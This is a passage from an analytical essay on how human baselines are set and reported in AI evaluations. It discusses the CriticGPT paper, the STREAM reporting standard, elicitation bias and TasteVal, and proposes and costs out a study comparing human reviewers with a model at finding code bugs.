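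The usual reply is that better review costs too much at the scale of training data. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Coding Jobs* (2026) gives a typical range of $35 to $140 an hour for coding roles, with a median of $60. In the invented table near the start, contractors found 45 of 100 flaws in 50 minutes, experts found 70 in four hours, and the model found 60. If each program contains one flaw and the times are per program, contractors at $60 an hour cost $50 per program, and experts at $140 an hour cost $560. For 100 programs, the experts find 25 more flaws than the contractors and cost $51,000 more, or about $2,000 per extra flaw. The model finds 15 more than the contractors for little more than the price of running it.

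With 100,000 programs, the experts would need 400,000 hours, a year's work for about 200 people, at a cost of $56 million. The reply is convincing at that scale but weaker for smaller sets. CriticGPT's training data included about 7,300 programs with human-written bug descriptions. Reviewing each for 50 minutes would cost about $365,000 at $60 an hour and $850,000 at $140. OpenAI could easily afford the difference, so cost is a poor reason not to try better-paid reviewers for a set of that size.

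Where the reply holds, it shows that a model can be worth using even though better reviewers exist, but it doesn't support the claim that people can't find the flaws.

### What STREAM asks for

Detailed rules for reporting a human baseline exist for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended reporting participants' expertise and training. STREAM, a standard McCaslin and colleagues published in August 2025, goes much further. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and set a minimum level and a full-credit level for each item.

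The last column below applies the same items to the CriticGPT paper. That paper came out 14 months before STREAM and is in a different field, so its gaps don't break any rule its researchers could have followed.

| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit | CriticGPT paper (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications | How the researchers recruited them | Gives experience and source, but not the number |
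| Human scores | Suitable summary statistics | Uncertainty, and why these statistics | Gives intervals for preference rates, but shows detection rates only in a chart |
| Time | Time allowed | Time people typically spent | Gives the median time spent, but no limit |
| Resources | What people could use | – | Lists running code and reference manuals |
| Incentives | – | How the researchers motivated people | Gives no pay or incentives |
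| Graders | Qualifications and affiliation | Number and recruitment | Names the pool, but not the number |
| Grading | Instructions, and whether grading was blind | Graders per item, and how they settled disagreements | Publishes the questions and states that grading was blind |

STREAM also requires researchers to disclose anything about recruitment that could bias the sample, any important differences between the human and AI tests, and any signs of poor motivation. These disclosures must appear in the developer's own report, even if another organisation tested the people. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why and offer another point of comparison. McCaslin and colleagues refer readers to a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues for further guidance on running and reporting baseline studies.

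McCaslin and colleagues include an invented example that would earn full credit. Fifteen experts with relevant PhDs have eight hours, internet access and no AI. They earn $200 an hour plus a bonus for high scores, and 14 of them rate their own effort at 8 out of 10 or higher. The bonus is at most $200, on top of up to $1,600 in base pay, so most of the motivation would have to come from something other than the bonus.

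*ABC-Bench*, for example, required its biology experts to have a relevant PhD or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology or cloning, and two years of Python, and checked their résumés. It banned AI help and checked compliance by reviewing screenshots from the hiring platform and comparing the experts' submissions with models' answers.

STREAM assesses the reporting, and a study can report a weak baseline perfectly. NTI (2026) adds that good reporting can't establish that two methods measure the same thing. Its working group on biological evaluations counts the human baseline as part of the test procedure, so this limit applies to baselines too. If one team gave experts an hour and another gave them a day, reporting the difference lets readers see it but doesn't make the two scores interchangeable.

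### Poor elicitation flatters the model

Elicitation means drawing out the best performance a person or model can give. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a poorly elicited human sample can give "an artificially low baseline", which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. In a critique study, the same fault makes the model look like a better critic, relative to people, than it is.

Let uₕ be the number of points by which people fall short of what they could have scored, and uₘ the same for the model. Then

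measured lead = (m − uₘ) − (h − uₕ) = true lead + uₕ − uₘ

Suppose experts could find 70 flaws but find only 55 because a flat fee gives them no reason to keep looking. A fully elicited model that finds 60 would appear to beat the experts by 5, even though it found 10 fewer than they could have.

Poor elicitation of the model has the opposite effect. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on software changes containing human-confirmed bugs. More reasoning effort raised detection from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. A study that compared well-paid experts with a model on its lowest reasoning setting could find people ahead only because of that setting.

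In a weapons test, a human baseline that is too low makes the model look dangerous, and the developer may add unnecessary safeguards. In a critique study, it makes the model look like a good replacement for people, and the developer may remove reviewers who would have caught more flaws. A developer promoting its own critic model benefits from this second error, so outsiders have a particular reason to check what conditions the human critics worked under.

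Whether elicitation is poor depends on the claim. If contractors normally work for a flat fee under a tight deadline, their score under those conditions is the correct baseline for the claim that a critic "would improve our current labelling", even if the score is low. Giving them bonuses and more time would make the critic look less useful than it would be in practice. The warning about poor elicitation applies to the other two claims, which are about what professionals or people in general can do.

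In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, three of the people behind STREAM, assessed developers' reports on three models from that spring. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), they found that Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When they added expert scores from other sources, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest.

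However, the experts in one of those tests had answered a harder version, in which they had to pick every correct option, while the model had to pick only one. Reed and colleagues disclose this mismatch. OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on an easier version and 44% on the harder one, though the questions differed slightly. A borrowed human score can therefore understate human performance by a similar amount, and readers will notice only if the report describes both tests.

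### TasteVal's well-prepared experts

*TasteVal* (October 2026) is a good example of strong elicitation on a different task. It tests research judgment, the ability to choose useful machine-learning experiments and interpret their results. The person or model being tested proposes each experiment, and the same AI coding agent runs it in either case, so programming skill has little effect on the score.

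The human baseline came from 24 researchers with experience directly related to their tasks, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before they started, each had 4 to 16 paid hours to read up on the field and write a short literature review, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. Like the models, they had 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor within 120 hours overall. They couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline.

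Claude Opus 5.5 beat that baseline, reaching comparable scores with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The researchers had prepared, had relevant experience and worked with the same budget, so it is hard to attribute the result to unfair conditions for the humans. The scoring also favored the researchers, since it compared the best human attempt with the model's average over six attempts.

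The experts and the model had equal budgets of computing time, but the human runs cost far more. An average human run cost $9,123, mostly in salary at $119 an hour, which implies roughly 75 hours of work. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, and the researchers suggest that the model could do considerably better if it had as much to spend. With 24 people and eight tasks, each task got about three human attempts, so a fourth expert might have set a higher baseline. The experts also didn't pool their ideas, so the result doesn't show that the model would beat a team.

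The paid preparation would be the most useful feature to copy in a critique study. Contractors like those in the 2024 study could be paid to spend a day reading about the Python library a program uses before they critique the program. Any improvement would show how much of their deficit came from knowledge they lacked but could quickly acquire.

### A design for one code-critique study

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model finds more bugs than people do, and how far the answer depends on the people's expertise and time. They could cross two grades of reviewer with two time budgets:

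| | One hour per change | Three hours per change |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors who label training data | 30 people | 30 people |
| Engineers who review similar code professionally | 30 people | 30 people |

The test set contains 300 changes to private software, each about 190 lines long, close to the median in the public part of Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Using private code lowers the risk that a model has trained on the fixes. Of the 300 changes, 240 contain one known bug and 60 contain none that anyone knows of, so reviewers can't assume there is something to find. Half the known bugs are ones that earlier reviewers caught, which favours people in the comparison. The other half are ones that earlier reviewers missed and users or developers found later, which puts people at a disadvantage. The mix also affects the model's score, since Yang and colleagues' best agent caught 79.6% of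 the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed.

Reading 190 lines takes 57 minutes at the 200 lines an hour that Kemerer and Paulk recommend. One hour therefore allows a single careful pass, and three hours leaves time to run the code and investigate suspected problems. The researchers assign the time budgets at random within each group. Each person reviews ten changes, and every change gets one review for each of the four combinations of group and time budget.

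**Pay and tools.** Everyone earns an hourly rate for the full session, even if they finish early. They also earn a bonus of $20 per confirmed flaw minus $20 per false alarm, which can't fall below zero. They can run the code, read the rest of the repository and search the web, but they can't use AI. The researchers check for AI use in the same ways as ABC-Bench did. The model gets the same repository and tools.

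**Grading.** The graders are engineers from other companies who belong to neither group. For each change, two graders separately grade all five critiques, four written by people and one by the model. The critiques share a common format, and the graders don't know who wrote which. They have a description of the known bug. All critics rank their comments by severity, and a bug counts as caught only if it is among the first five, so critics can't gain by listing every possible complaint. The graders also check the remaining comments to count false alarms and previously unknown bugs.

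### How many changes, and at what price?

For a study with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap, the number of changes with known bugs is roughly

n = 7.84 × [m(1 − m) + h(1 − h)] ÷ (m − h)²

with m and h as proportions. Yang and colleagues' best agent, using Claude Opus 5, caught 71.9% of bugs in public code within its first five comments. If the model in this study catches 72% and a group of people catches 60%, n is about 240.

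Detection would probably be lower on private code, where agents' scores fell by up to 25.5 points in Yang and colleagues' tests, but this would hardly affect the required sample size. If the model caught 50% and the people 38%, the study would need about 264 changes.

The formula treats every review as independent, but the reviews are not fully independent. Each person reviews several changes, so one unusually good reviewer affects several results, which makes the estimate less precise. All the critics review the same changes, which makes the estimate more precise. The two effects may roughly cancel, but a pilot with a dozen reviewers would give a better idea of whether they do.

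| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing and checking the changes | 300 × 2 hours at $140 | $84,000 |
| Contractors | 300 × 4 hours at $60 | $72,000 |
| Engineers | 300 × 4 hours at $140 | $168,000 |
| Bonuses | 1,200 reviews at $25 on average | $30,000 |
| Graders | 300 × 2 people × 1.5 hours at $140 | $126,000 |
| Total | | $480,000 |

The hourly rates are the median and the top of the typical range in AITraining.jobs' coding listings. The hours for preparation and grading are guesses, and the total leaves out recruitment, platform fees and running the model. Preparation is worth paying for. Yang and colleagues checked 40 bugs from their largely automated process and found that three were not real bugs that a reviewer could have detected.

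For $480,000, the study could detect a gap of about 12 points between the model and any one cell. It could detect a smaller average effect, 9 or 10 points, for expertise or extra time, because each of those comparisons uses all four cells. It could not reliably detect whether extra time helps engineers more than contractors unless the difference were nearly 20 points.

The cost of a study also depends on the claim it tests. A developer who only wants to know whether a critic would improve its labelling could drop the engineers and the three-hour sessions, and compare contractors with and without the critic under their normal pay and deadlines. At the same hourly rates and without bonuses, that would cost about $200,000. To show that a model is no more than five percentage points worse than professionals, if both actually catch 72%, researchers would need about 1,260 changes with known bugs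 instead of 240.

The best-attainable baseline requires no new reviews. Two engineers already review every change, so the researchers can merge their lists into a panel of two, or add the contractors' lists for a panel of four. They would also have to merge and count the false alarms, and two engineers are still a small panel. To support a claim about what people can't find, the researchers could give three more engineers a day to review each change in which only the model caught a bug.

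Besides the items in STREAM, the researchers should publish each critic's false alarms and a grid with a row for each known bug and a column for each critic, showing whether the critic caught the bug and after how many minutes. Readers could then work out the scores of the average reviewer, the best reviewer, or a panel of any size, or the scores after 30 minutes, and check a claim against the baseline it needs.
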